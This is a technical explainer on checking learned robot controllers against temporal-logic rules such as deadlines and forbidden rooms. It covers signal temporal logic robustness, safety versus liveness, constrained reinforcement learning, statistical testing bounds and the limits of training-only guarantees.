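# Runtime monitoring of learned robot controllers against temporal rules, and why training alone does not guarantee them

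## What does it mean for a learned robot controller to obey a rule about time?

Runtime monitoring means checking a system's behaviour against a precisely stated rule while the system runs. Engineers have done this for software and electronic circuits for decades. Robots are harder to monitor because a growing number of them use a learned controller, also called a policy. This is a trained model that maps what the robot observes, often together with an instruction in plain language, to the robot's next action. No programmer wrote that behaviour line by line, so no one can tell from the code whether the robot will follow a rule such as "reach the charger within 60 steps and never enter the bedroom". Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how events unfold, gives such a rule an exact meaning, so a separate program can check what the robot does against it.

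### How a learned controller picks an action

Learned controllers vary widely in size. A small one may be a neural network with a few thousand adjustable numbers that reads the robot's position and speed and returns a motor command. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large pre-trained models that take camera images and a language instruction and output robot actions. They can often handle rooms and objects that were not in their training data.

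The last step of the computation can be the same for both. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, describe controllers that choose from a finite list of actions. In their simulated homes the navigation actions move the robot 0.2 m forward or backward, or turn it on the spot by 30° or 6° in either direction. At each time step the model takes in the history so far (images, earlier actions, the instruction) and computes one number per action, called a score or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

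$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model gives "move ahead" a score of 2, "turn left" 1, "turn right" 0 and "move back" −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The software draws one action at random with these probabilities, the robot carries it out, the camera delivers a new image, and the cycle repeats. Because the exponential of any finite score is positive, softmax can make an action unlikely but never impossible. With these scores, the robot moves back about three times in a hundred.

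A robot arm moves continuously, so it has no natural list of moves to choose from. Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) divide each dimension of the arm's motion into small intervals and sample one from a softmax distribution, while others generate continuous movements, usually starting from random noise. Either way, the output is partly random. A controller that samples its actions is a stochastic policy, so the same robot, started twice in the same hallway with the same instruction, may take different routes.

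A trace is the recorded sequence of states or observations from one run. Rules about time apply to traces, and each trace either satisfies a rule or violates it. Saying that a controller obeys the rule is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the trace of today's run satisfies the rule, that traces satisfy it with at least some stated probability, or that every trace the controller could produce satisfies it. A single run without a violation establishes the first claim but is weak evidence for the other two.

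### A robot, a charger and a bedroom

Yüksel and Aksaray describe a robot told to "find the TV remote" that must also reach a charging station within 60 time steps because of its limited battery. In one of their simulations, the robot has to find an alarm clock and stay out of the bedroom. These cases can be combined into a running example in which a home robot must reach the charger by a deadline and never enter the bedroom while it looks for an object.

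The model receives the instruction but not the rule. When Yüksel and Aksaray ran FLaRe, a navigation model, on the alarm-clock task without imposing any rule, the robot went straight to the bedroom and found a clock there. It followed the instruction but violated the rule. FLaRe was never given a rule, so this doesn't show that it ignores rules. But a controller can evidently be very good at its task and still break a rule that its instruction leaves out.

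For robot arms, the instruction itself may contain rules of this kind. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, point out that plain-language instructions often include spatial, temporal and logical requirements that must hold throughout a task. They built a benchmark of 49 pairs, each combining a manipulation task with a constraint, and wrote the requirements in the same logic that Yüksel and Aksaray use.

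### From "eventually" to "within 60 steps"

That logic comes from work on software. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove things about programs that are never supposed to halt, such as operating systems. The usual notion of correctness, that a program stops and returns the right answer, doesn't apply to them. Pnueli instead stated what must hold along the whole sequence of states, for example that two processes never use a shared resource at once, or that the system eventually answers every request. The paper mentions in passing that the framework also fits "Robot driving programs".

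Pnueli worked with two operators, "always" and "eventually". Linear temporal logic (LTL), as people use it today, also has "until":

- $G\,\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $F\,\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ (until): $\varphi_2$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every step before that one.

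"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined using "until". "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$". In LTL, the robot's rule is $F\,\text{charger} \wedge G\,\neg\text{bedroom}$, where $F$ means "eventually", $G$ means "always", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".

This formula omits the deadline, so a robot that reaches the charger next week still satisfies it. Pnueli was aware of this gap and explicitly set aside questions such as whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. The formula also treats "at the charger" as either true or false, although the robot measures a distance.

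Signal temporal logic (STL) fixes both problems. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004, and Maler recalls in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that the original motivation came from circuits that mix analogue and digital signals. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) summarise STL as LTL plus time windows and numerical predicates in their paper on *RTAMT*, a software library that generates monitors. A predicate compares a number computed from the state with a threshold, as in $g(x) < d$. A window $[a,b]$ restricts an operator to the period from $a$ to $b$ steps from now, so $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at least once in the window, and $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ means that it holds throughout the window.

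Let $c$ be the robot's distance to the charger in metres, and count the robot as "at the charger" when $c < 0.5$. Let $b$ be its distance to the bedroom, taken as negative inside the room. The rule becomes

$$\varphi = F_{[0,60]}(c < 0.5)\ \wedge\ G_{[0,60]}\,\neg(b < 0).$$

Operators can also nest. Yüksel and Aksaray's actual charger requirement was $F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}\,\text{charger}$, which means that within 150 steps the robot must be at the charger and then stay there for 10 steps. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* uses the same pattern for a circuit whose signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay below 1 for at least 300.

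Authors disagree about what "until" requires at the moment of the switch. Yüksel and Aksaray require the first condition to hold up to and including the step at which the second becomes true, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues do not require it at that step. Under the inclusive definition, no trace can satisfy "not at the charger until at the charger", because the robot would have to be at the charger and away from it at the same step. Under the other definition, the formula means "eventually at the charger". "Always" and "eventually" mean the same thing under both definitions, so the running example is unaffected, but someone who copies a formula containing "until" from one tool to another can end up with a different rule.

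### By how much does a trace satisfy the rule?

A true-or-false verdict treats a robot that skirts the bedroom door by a centimetre like one that never leaves the kitchen. STL also comes with a number, the robustness, which is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. (At exactly zero the sign settles nothing, and Yüksel and Aksaray count only strictly positive values as satisfaction.) One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards. Write $\rho(\varphi, t)$ for the robustness of $\varphi$ at step $t$:

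- For a predicate $g(x) < d$, it is the margin $d - g(x_t)$.
- For $\neg\varphi$, flip the sign.
- For $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$, take the smaller of the two values; for "or", the larger.
- For $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, take the smallest value of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over the steps $t'$ in the window, because "always" is only as good as its worst moment.
- For $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, take the largest value over the window, because one good moment is enough.
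- For $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$, take for each candidate switching step the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s value there and $\varphi_1$'s worst value up to it, then keep the best candidate.

Here is a short trace of the home robot with five samples, so the window shrinks from $[0,60]$ to $[0,4]$.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to charger $c$ (m) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
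| Charger margin $0.5 - c$ | −2.5 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Distance to bedroom $b$ (m) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The charger part is an "eventually", so its score is the largest margin in the second row, 0.2, from the final sample. In the bedroom part, the predicate $b < 0$ has margin $-b$, and the negation flips it back to $b$. "Always" takes the smallest value in the third row, 0.4, from step 2. The "and" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the rule scores 0.2.

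The same trace fails a slightly stricter rule, $F_{[0,3]}\,G_{[0,1]}(c < 0.5)$, which requires the robot to arrive and stay for one more step. The inner "always" takes the smaller of each pair of neighbouring margins, which gives −2.5, −1.7, −0.9 and −0.3. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of these, −0.3, which is negative because the robot reached the charger but was not there for two consecutive samples.

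In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved that if a signal has robustness $\varepsilon > 0$, then every other signal that stays within $\varepsilon$ of it at all times also satisfies the formula. Their proof concerns metric temporal logic, the logic with time windows that STL extends with numerical predicates. For the home robot, a score of 0.2 means that if the position estimate was wrong by less than 0.2 m at every step, the robot still kept the rule. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of two signals that both meet the requirement "after a drop below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it comfortably, but the other meets it so narrowly that a little noise is enough to make it fail.

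Negative scores similarly measure the size of the failure. Yamaguchi and colleagues show two runs of a standard industrial controller whose output should never exceed 1.1. The first run scores +0.048 because its output peaked 0.048 below the limit, and the second scores −0.198 because its output peaked 0.198 above it.

The score can understate the true margin, though this errs on the side of caution. For example, "at the charger or not at the charger" is true of any trace, yet at a distance of 0.3 m the recursion gives it only $\max(0.2, -0.2) = 0.2$. Rules that mix units are more awkward. Another of Yüksel and Aksaray's rules requires the robot to stand at the kitchen counter and face the stove, and a minimum over metres and degrees means little unless someone first chooses a common scale. Their method avoids this problem by using only the sign of the robustness.

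The discrete-time version of STL checks only the sampled moments, so it would miss a visit to the bedroom that began and ended between two samples in the table. The closest pair of neighbouring samples lies 0.6 m and 0.4 m from the room, so the robot would have to travel at least 1.0 m between them to enter and leave. If the robot can't travel that far in one sampling period, such a visit is ruled out. Its speed limit needs checking, because it covered at least 0.8 m between the first two samples. Fainekos and Pappas give general conditions of this kind, under which a check on samples also holds for the continuous movement.

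### Which rules can a finite trace break?

The discussion so far assumed a complete trace, but a robot that is still moving has produced only the beginning of one. Whether that beginning can already break a rule depends on the kind of rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction between these kinds its standard form. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences.

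A property $P$ is a safety property if every execution that violates $P$ has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution that satisfies $P$. "Never enter the bedroom" is a safety property because once the robot has crossed the threshold, nothing it does later can undo the violation. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to an execution that satisfies $P$. "Eventually reach the charger", with no deadline, is a liveness property because a robot that hasn't reached the charger after 10,000 steps could still reach it at step 10,001, so no finite trace can violate the rule.

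Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Stay off the charger until you have checked the stove" has a safety part (the robot never docks before the check) and a liveness part (the check eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Adding a deadline to "eventually reach the charger" turns it into a safety property. If the rule is "reach the charger within 60 steps", a trace that gets to step 60 without a visit has broken it for good. The rule counts as a safety property even though it still describes something good that should happen and nothing about it is "safe" in the everyday sense. If the last charger distance in the five-sample trace were 0.6 m instead of 0.3 m, the charger part would score −0.1, and so would the whole rule, whatever the robot did from step 5 onwards. A fixed number of steps is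 enough to evaluate any STL formula whose windows are all finite. Yüksel and Aksaray's docking requirement needs 160 steps, up to 150 to arrive and 10 to stay.

This is the main reason practical rules for robots have deadlines, at least where a program has to detect violations. But a deadline guarantees only that a violation eventually becomes visible, which may be late. A robot 5 m from the charger with time for only two steps of 0.2 m can't reach it before the deadline. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, it hasn't yet violated the rule, because the definition allows every conceivable continuation, including jumps that no robot can make.

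### Verifying, monitoring and enforcing

Verifying a controller means showing, before deployment, that every run it could produce satisfies the rule. Pnueli proved that an algorithm can always decide this for systems with finitely many states. Fainekos and Pappas note that for physical systems, which have continuous states, the problem is undecidable in most cases. Maler lists three things verification needs in practice: a very faithful model of the system, requirements that accurately separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough to compute with. Maler thinks few physical systems meet even the first two conditions. A home robot driven by a VLA looks harder to verify than most, because nobody has an exact model of what its camera will show in an arbitrary flat, and exhaustively analysing a network with billions of parameters is far from feasible.

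Monitoring requires much less than verification. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the rule is satisfied, violated or undecided, meaning the run could still go either way. In Maler's terms, verification has to establish that all possible behaviours lie inside the set of permitted ones, while monitoring only has to establish whether one given behaviour does. The monitor needs only the trace, which can come from ten lines of code, a VLA or a recording, so the controller can remain a black box. Researchers were already building such tools for software before a 2001 workshop named the field runtime verification, and STL extended the approach to the continuous signals that robots produce.

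Monitoring checks only the runs it observes. Maler and Ničković call it incomplete because it catches faults without guaranteeing that the system is correct. This matters even when the task and the home stay the same, since a stochastic policy may act differently on tomorrow's run. A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it, as when it reports that the robot is already in a bedroom it was forbidden to enter.

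Runtime enforcement means changing the controller's actions during the run to prevent a violation. Maler describes the simplest version: if a quantity must stay below a limit, raise a flag when it gets alarmingly close and steer the system back. If the controller samples its actions from a list, an enforcer can instead mask the offending ones by setting their probability to zero before the draw. Both versions need control over the robot's actions, which a monitor does not. Unlike a monitor that only judges the past, they also need to predict where an action will lead, usually with a dynamics model, a function that predicts the robot's next state from its present state and action. If that model is wrong about how far the robot rolls after braking, the robot can enter the bedroom even while the enforcer is running.

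## Why can training not guarantee that a stochastic controller obeys the rule?

A monitor or an enforcer is a second program that someone has to write, run and trust. Nobody would need one if training could produce a controller that kept the rule in every run. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) write in *SafeDec* that, because large navigation models are stochastic, "it is difficult to guarantee strict satisfaction of safety constraints through training alone".

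Guaranteeing that a stochastic controller obeys the rule is difficult but not impossible. For example, a robot that starts 20 m from the bedroom and moves at most 0.2 m per step can't get there within 60 steps, whatever its controller does. There are less trivial exceptions, but each relies on something besides training. Several separate arguments support the claim that a guarantee is difficult, and they differ a lot in strength.

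### Small probabilities over many steps

Softmax gives every action with a finite score a nonzero probability, so training can reduce a bad action's probability but not eliminate it, and the reduction slows as training proceeds. In imitation learning, a model learns to copy demonstrated actions, usually by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them. The slope of this loss with respect to any other action's score equals that action's current probability, so the updates to a bad action's score weaken as its probability falls. The slope is 3,000 times smaller at a probability of 0.0001 than at 0.3.

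Small probabilities add up over a run. Suppose that at each step the controller has probability $p$ of sampling an action that breaks the rule, given that it hasn't broken it yet. It gets through one step with probability $1-p$ and through $T$ steps with probability $(1-p)^T$, so

$$P(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) = 1-(1-p)^T.$$

If a controller breaks the rule with probability $p$ at each step, the probability that it breaks the rule at least once in $T$ steps is $1-(1-p)^T$. With $p = 0.0001$ and $T = 500$, this is about 4.9%, and it passes one half after about 6,900 steps. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as $p$ is the probability of a violation at each step given everything that has happened before.

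The positive probability of a bad action rules out a strict guarantee in theory, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. In most of a run no single action can break the rule, because a robot in the middle of the kitchen is many steps from the bedroom. If only 20 of the 500 steps take the robot close enough to the door, the same $p$ gives a risk of about 0.2% instead of 4.9%. The probability also falls exponentially with the gap between scores. If a bad action scores 9.2 below the only good one, its probability is about 0.0001. With a gap of 20 it is about two in a billion, and 500 such steps add up to a risk of about one in a million. At a gap of roughly 100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly zero. But the gap depends on what the camera sees, and nobody can check it for every image the robot might receive.

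Controllers with continuous actions raise the same issue. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a humanoid robot and a drone with controllers that sample commands from a Gaussian distribution, which puts some probability near every possible command. They note that one can truncate the distribution to a bounded range without losing performance in practice. Truncation excludes extreme commands, but the range still includes an ordinary step forward, which can be enough to cross a threshold.

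### Removing the randomness

A simple remedy would be to stop sampling or restrict it to fewer actions. Greedy selection always takes the action with the highest score. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely actions, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely actions whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. Both set every other action's probability to zero.

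In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 drops only the last action, "move back". That helps if the bedroom is behind the robot. If the bedroom is straight ahead, the violating action is the most likely one, and greedy selection raises its probability from 0.64 to 1. This case is realistic, since the navigation model that went into the bedroom for an alarm clock was doing what its training had made likely. These methods rank actions by the probabilities the model assigns, and if the model was never given the rule, those probabilities don't take it into account.

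Greedy selection makes a controller easier to analyse, since the same input always produces the same action. But the inputs still vary unpredictably from run to run, because wheels slip and people move chairs. Kapoor and colleagues blame the stochastic nature of the models, but a deterministic controller can also break the rule, and will do so again if the same sequence of inputs recurs.

### Averages and single runs

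Reinforcement learning is the other main way to train a robot's controller. The controller tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that the total reward rises on average. The standard way to add safety is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost $c_t$ for undesirable events and a budget $B$:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le B.$$

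The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all runs the controller could produce. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this formulation among the most popular and gives one reason, which is that the constraint has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so existing theory and algorithms also apply to it.

Suppose the cost is 1 each time the robot enters the bedroom, and the budget is 0.1. A controller that enters once in every tenth run satisfies the constraint exactly, as does one that enters ten times in every hundredth run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a CMDP can accept violations in all runs as long as their amount stays within the limit. Here, a budget of 1 would let the robot enter the bedroom once in every run.

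The budget does limit how many runs can go wrong. Let $C$ be the number of entries in one run. In a run with a violation $C$ is at least 1, and in a clean run it is 0, so $C$ is never smaller than an indicator that equals 1 for a violating run and 0 for a clean one. Taking averages on both sides gives

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.1.$$

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that cannot be negative: $P(C \ge k) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/k$. With a budget of 0.1, at most one run in ten violates the rule, and at most one in a hundred violates it ten times or more.

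Without further assumptions, nobody can improve this bound much. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove the relevant result in *Beyond Average Safety* for fine-tuned language models, where developers often limit the average loss of safe behaviour over a set of test prompts. Small losses on many prompts can offset large losses on a few. For any limit on the average and any larger threshold for a single prompt, a fixed share of prompts can therefore exceed the threshold while the average stays within the limit, provided that the share times the threshold is below the limit.

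The alternative is a chance constraint, which limits the share of runs that go wrong:

$$P(\text{the robot stays out of the bedroom at every step}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A tight enough budget implies a chance constraint. If the robot spends on average at most $\delta$ steps per run in the bedroom, then by the same inequality at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs include any such step. The reverse does not hold. If the robot enters the bedroom in one run in a hundred and stays there for 200 steps, the chance constraint with $\delta = 0.01$ holds, but the average is 2 steps per run, 200 times the budget that would have implied the constraint. Chen and colleagues argue for imposing the chance constraint directly, because the budget rules out controllers that would have been acceptable and may reduce reward.

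When the CMDP's budget $\delta$ is exactly zero, the two formulations coincide, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability 1. But a softmax controller with finite scores cannot meet a zero budget if it ever comes within one step of a violation, because it gives every action a positive probability, including the one that breaks the rule.

Practical algorithms also weaken what the budget guarantees about runs, because they usually discount the future, multiplying a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the bedroom at step 300 counts as a cost of only about 0.05. Mestres and colleagues derive a formula for the effect on the guarantee. For a run of 500 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted share of violating runs grows by a factor of about 30, so a budget meant to allow violations in 1%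 of runs guarantees only that no more than about 30% violate the rule. Tightening the budget by the same factor compensates for this but makes the controller more cautious.

Mestres and colleagues extended a training method to cover chance constraints, but found that using such a constraint directly tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal is too sparse, since each run yields only a single yes or no. In their experiments, they went back to a smoothed cumulative cost.

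Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint is nearly met after every training update, up to an error that comes from biased and noisy estimates. This guarantee requires enough simulated runs for each update. For a network with 10,000 parameters, gradient estimates bounded by 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.001 per update, their formula gives about 35 million runs per update. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the controllers they put on the humanoid and the drone.

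GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) show in *CORE-RL* how much a single run can differ from the average. They trained simulated robots with an average cost limit of 25, then judged each run separately. For one controller on a goal-reaching task with small disturbances, their upper bound on the share of failed runs was 3.3% when each run could cost up to 100, but 47.5% when each run had to stay within 25, the average limit used in training.

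### What clean test runs establish

A developer can test the trained controller many times and count violations. This requires no assumptions about the training, but no finite number of runs without a violation shows that the violation rate is zero.

Let $q$ be the true share of runs that violate the rule. If runs are independent, the probability that all $N$ obey the rule is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, which is close to $3/N$. If the true rate were higher, $N$ runs without a violation would occur less than 5% of the time, so the test excludes higher rates at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the figures for 20 and 50 runs; the other figures follow from the same formula.

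| Clean runs | Violation rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 13.9% |
| 50 | above 5.8% |
| 200 | above about 1.5% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% |
| 3 million | above about one in a million |

At one minute each, 3 million runs would take one robot 5.7 years of continuous operation. Any failure increases the number of runs needed. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

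For many household rules, a violation rate below one in a thousand may be good enough, and 3,000 runs without a violation are feasible. But the calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution the robot will meet in use. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or one continuous session. Two hundred runs in the same flat on the same afternoon therefore provide less evidence than two hundred independent ones. Simulation makes millions of runs feasible, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator. A bound for one set of trained weights also doesn't carry over to the next version of the model.

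The rate of bad runs can change drastically in situations unlike the test conditions. GS and colleagues ran one controller 10,000 times on the goal-reaching task with perfect sensors, and 2.1% of runs exceeded a cost of 100. When they added random noise to the sensor readings, the share rose to 11.2% with noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range, and to 15.2% at 10%. Noise of the same relative size in the motor commands made almost no difference, so the effect of one kind of disturbance did not predict the effect of the other. The average cost rose only from 29.3 to 31.8 under the 5% sensor noise, so someone watching only the average would have seen little sign that the share of bad runs had grown fivefold.

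A large sample does not help if it misses the dangerous inputs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers on each of two navigation tasks and picked the best five for each. On the simpler task, moving a particle to a target past obstacles, none of the five collided in 100 random trials. A program that searches a network's whole input range for unsafe decisions then found some in all five. In a separate evaluation, the same controllers had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those percentages refer to runs, the absence of collisions in the random trials is unsurprising, because 100 trials without a collision rule out only rates above about 3%.

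### What a learner cannot find out

The arguments so far concern particular training methods. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask what any learning algorithm could guarantee. Their learner acts in a Markov decision process, a finite set of states and actions with a fixed but unknown probability for each next state. The learner tries actions, observes the results, and outputs a controller after $N$ observations.

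They use a standard called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A rule is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm, in every such environment, has probability at least $1-\delta$ of outputting a controller whose chance of satisfying the rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable. The number of observations the algorithm needs may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

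Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a trace satisfies it. The liveness property "eventually reach the charger" fails this test. The safety property "never enter the bedroom" also fails if it has no time limit, because a robot that has stayed out for a million steps might go in on the next one. With a limit of 60 steps, both rules pass.

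The proof uses pairs of environments that look identical until something rare happens. A household example is a hall with two buttons, one that opens the door to the charger and one that opens the door to the bedroom. The robot stays in whichever room it enters. Each press works with a small probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. A second hall has the buttons swapped. In either hall, the best controller presses the button for the charger door until it opens, and reaches the charger with probability 1.

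A learner that has not yet seen a door open has no evidence about which hall it is in. Whatever controller it outputs, its chance of being right is at most one half in at least one of the two halls. The probability that $N$ presses open any door is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, the expression that described the accumulation of risk. There a small $p$ did damage because the run was long, whereas here it does damage because the learner never sees the event. To be right with probability $1-\delta$ in both halls, the learner needs at least

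$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

observations. For $\delta = 0.1$ that is 161 when $p$ is 0.01, about 16,000 when $p$ is 0.0001 and about 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. The learner doesn't know $p$, so no number fixed in advance is enough.

The same halls are a counterexample for "never enter the bedroom". For other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that if no fixed horizon exists, some infinite trace could have switched from satisfying the formula to violating it, or the reverse, after any number of repetitions of a loop. They then build a similar counterexample in which the loop is the hall and the two outcomes are the rooms.

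A deadline removes the obstacle, but PAC-learnability only compares a controller with the best one available, so it doesn't mean that the controller obeys the rule. With $p = 0.0001$ and 60 steps, even the best controller reaches the charger in only about 0.6% of runs. A controller that picks the wrong button never reaches the charger, but it is only about 0.6 percentage points worse than the best, so it counts as nearly optimal if $\epsilon$ is one percentage point.

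The theorem is therefore less relevant to practical robots than its wording suggests. It does not apply to the running example, which has a deadline. Where it does apply, the learner fails because it does not know the environment, whether or not the controller samples its actions. The theorem also covers only the worst case. Some algorithm may still learn an unbounded rule well in a given home, and the ones that Yang and colleagues tested did learn, but they needed more observations as $p$ shrank. The positive half of the theorem is also limited, because the permitted number of observations grows with the number of states, and a robot that sees through a camera has an enormous number of states.

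The theorem also does not apply when the learner has certain prior knowledge. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier algorithms with guarantees for unbounded rules, several of which assume knowledge of either which transitions are possible or the smallest nonzero transition probability. In the hall, knowing that every button has at least a 1% chance of working on each press would be enough to decide how long to keep pressing. The ability to try any action in any state at will would not be enough, because the theorem also covers learners with that ability.

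### Guarantees that rest on more than training

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) uses partial knowledge of the environment to train a simulated drone on an 8 × 8 grid. In each 62-step episode, the drone has to pick up a parcel, deliver it to one of two places and return to base. It earns reward for flying over areas worth monitoring. The drone isn't given the exact transition probabilities, but it is given the possible moves and the fact that each action has its intended effect at least 90% of the time.

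The algorithm uses this to compute a lower bound on the probability of finishing in time. Suppose $k$ steps remain and the task needs $d$ more successful moves. A slip uses up one step and may require another to undo, so the drone can slip up to $(k-d)/2$ times, rounded down, and still finish. With ten steps left and eight moves to go, it can slip once, and the probability of at most one slip in ten steps is about 0.74. With nine moves to go, it cannot slip at all, and the bound drops to 0.35. If the user asks for a satisfaction probability of 0.7, the algorithm removes in advance every action that could leave the drone with ten steps left and nine moves to go. If no actions remain, a fixed fallback policy takes the shortest route to completing the task.

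Over 400,000 episodes, the drone completed the task in 85.3%, against the 70% required. The separate deadlines for pick-up, delivery and return could be extended as long as everything fit into the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarded only for completing the task, succeeded in 35.8% of episodes. That figure includes all its early failures, and by the end it had also learned the route. The 70% guarantee comes from the known transitions, the removal of actions and the fallback policy. It does not come from learning, because it holds from the first episode, before the drone has learned anything. Learning only chooses among the actions that remain. The guarantee is also probabilistic and allows a failure probability of up to 30%.

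In formal verification, the user specifies a condition on a finished network's inputs, such as "there is an obstacle directly to the left", and an output that must not occur under that condition, such as "turn left". The verifier then either finds an input that meets the condition and triggers the bad output, or proves that none exists. A proof covers every input in the stated range, including untested ones, because it comes from an exhaustive analysis of the network's fixed weights.

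Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of trained controllers in this way and found none that was safe over its entire input range. This standard is strict, since some of those inputs may never arise in a real run. But the verifier could also certify parts of the range in which a controller never made an unsafe decision, so a trained network does have a guarantee in those parts. The networks were small. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in the worst case, and Corsi and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to verify large language models. A VLA contains such a model. For rules about time, extending a proof about single decisions to whole traces also requires a description of how the robot moves.

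A third possibility is to build the network so that it cannot produce a forbidden output. This is easy for a speed limit. If the last layer computes $0.5\tanh(x)$, where $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, the commanded speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s, whether the weights are trained or random, so again the guarantee comes from the architecture. The bedroom rule is harder because the set of forbidden actions changes with the robot's position. Kapoor and colleagues handle such rules by setting the score of each forbidden action to minus infinity just before the softmax, which makes its probability exactly zero. To identify these actions, their software needs the robot's position and a dynamics model, and their claim that the rules are satisfied applies only under the assumed dynamics. They also tried a softer version that shifts probability towards safer actions but leaves every action with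 a positive probability, so small risks can again add up over a long run.

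## How far does safety training reduce violations in practice?

Training can make violations rarer without ruling them out, so its practical value depends on how many remain. Violations are common without safety training. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) expresses safety requirements for simulated manipulation tasks, such as limits on contact and on disturbing nearby objects, in STL and checks recorded runs against them. Fifteen tabletop controllers completed their tasks more than 90% of the time, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one requirement.

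Those figures are shares of runs. Many studies of safety training instead report the average amount of violation per run, which is a poor guide to how many runs had no violations. These studies also mostly test rules that the developers already knew during training.

### From a temporal rule to a reward

Reinforcement learning works best with a numerical reward after every action, but a temporal rule applies to a whole trace. The trace's robustness could serve as a reward at the end of the run, but hundreds of actions would then share a single number, making it hard for the algorithm to determine which of them mattered.

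Rewarding each step raises another problem, because the right action can depend on the past. Suppose the home robot is in the hall at step 40. If it docked at step 10, it can keep looking for the TV remote, but if it hasn't docked yet, it should head for the charger. The camera image is the same in both cases, so a controller that receives only the current image can't choose correctly in both.

*Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) gives a numerical example. A point on a line must visit both the negative and the positive side at least once in any four consecutive samples. If it reached 1.5 via −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, it must turn back at once, because its only negative position is about to drop out of the four-sample window. If it came via −1.5, −2.5 and −0.5, it can stay where it is.

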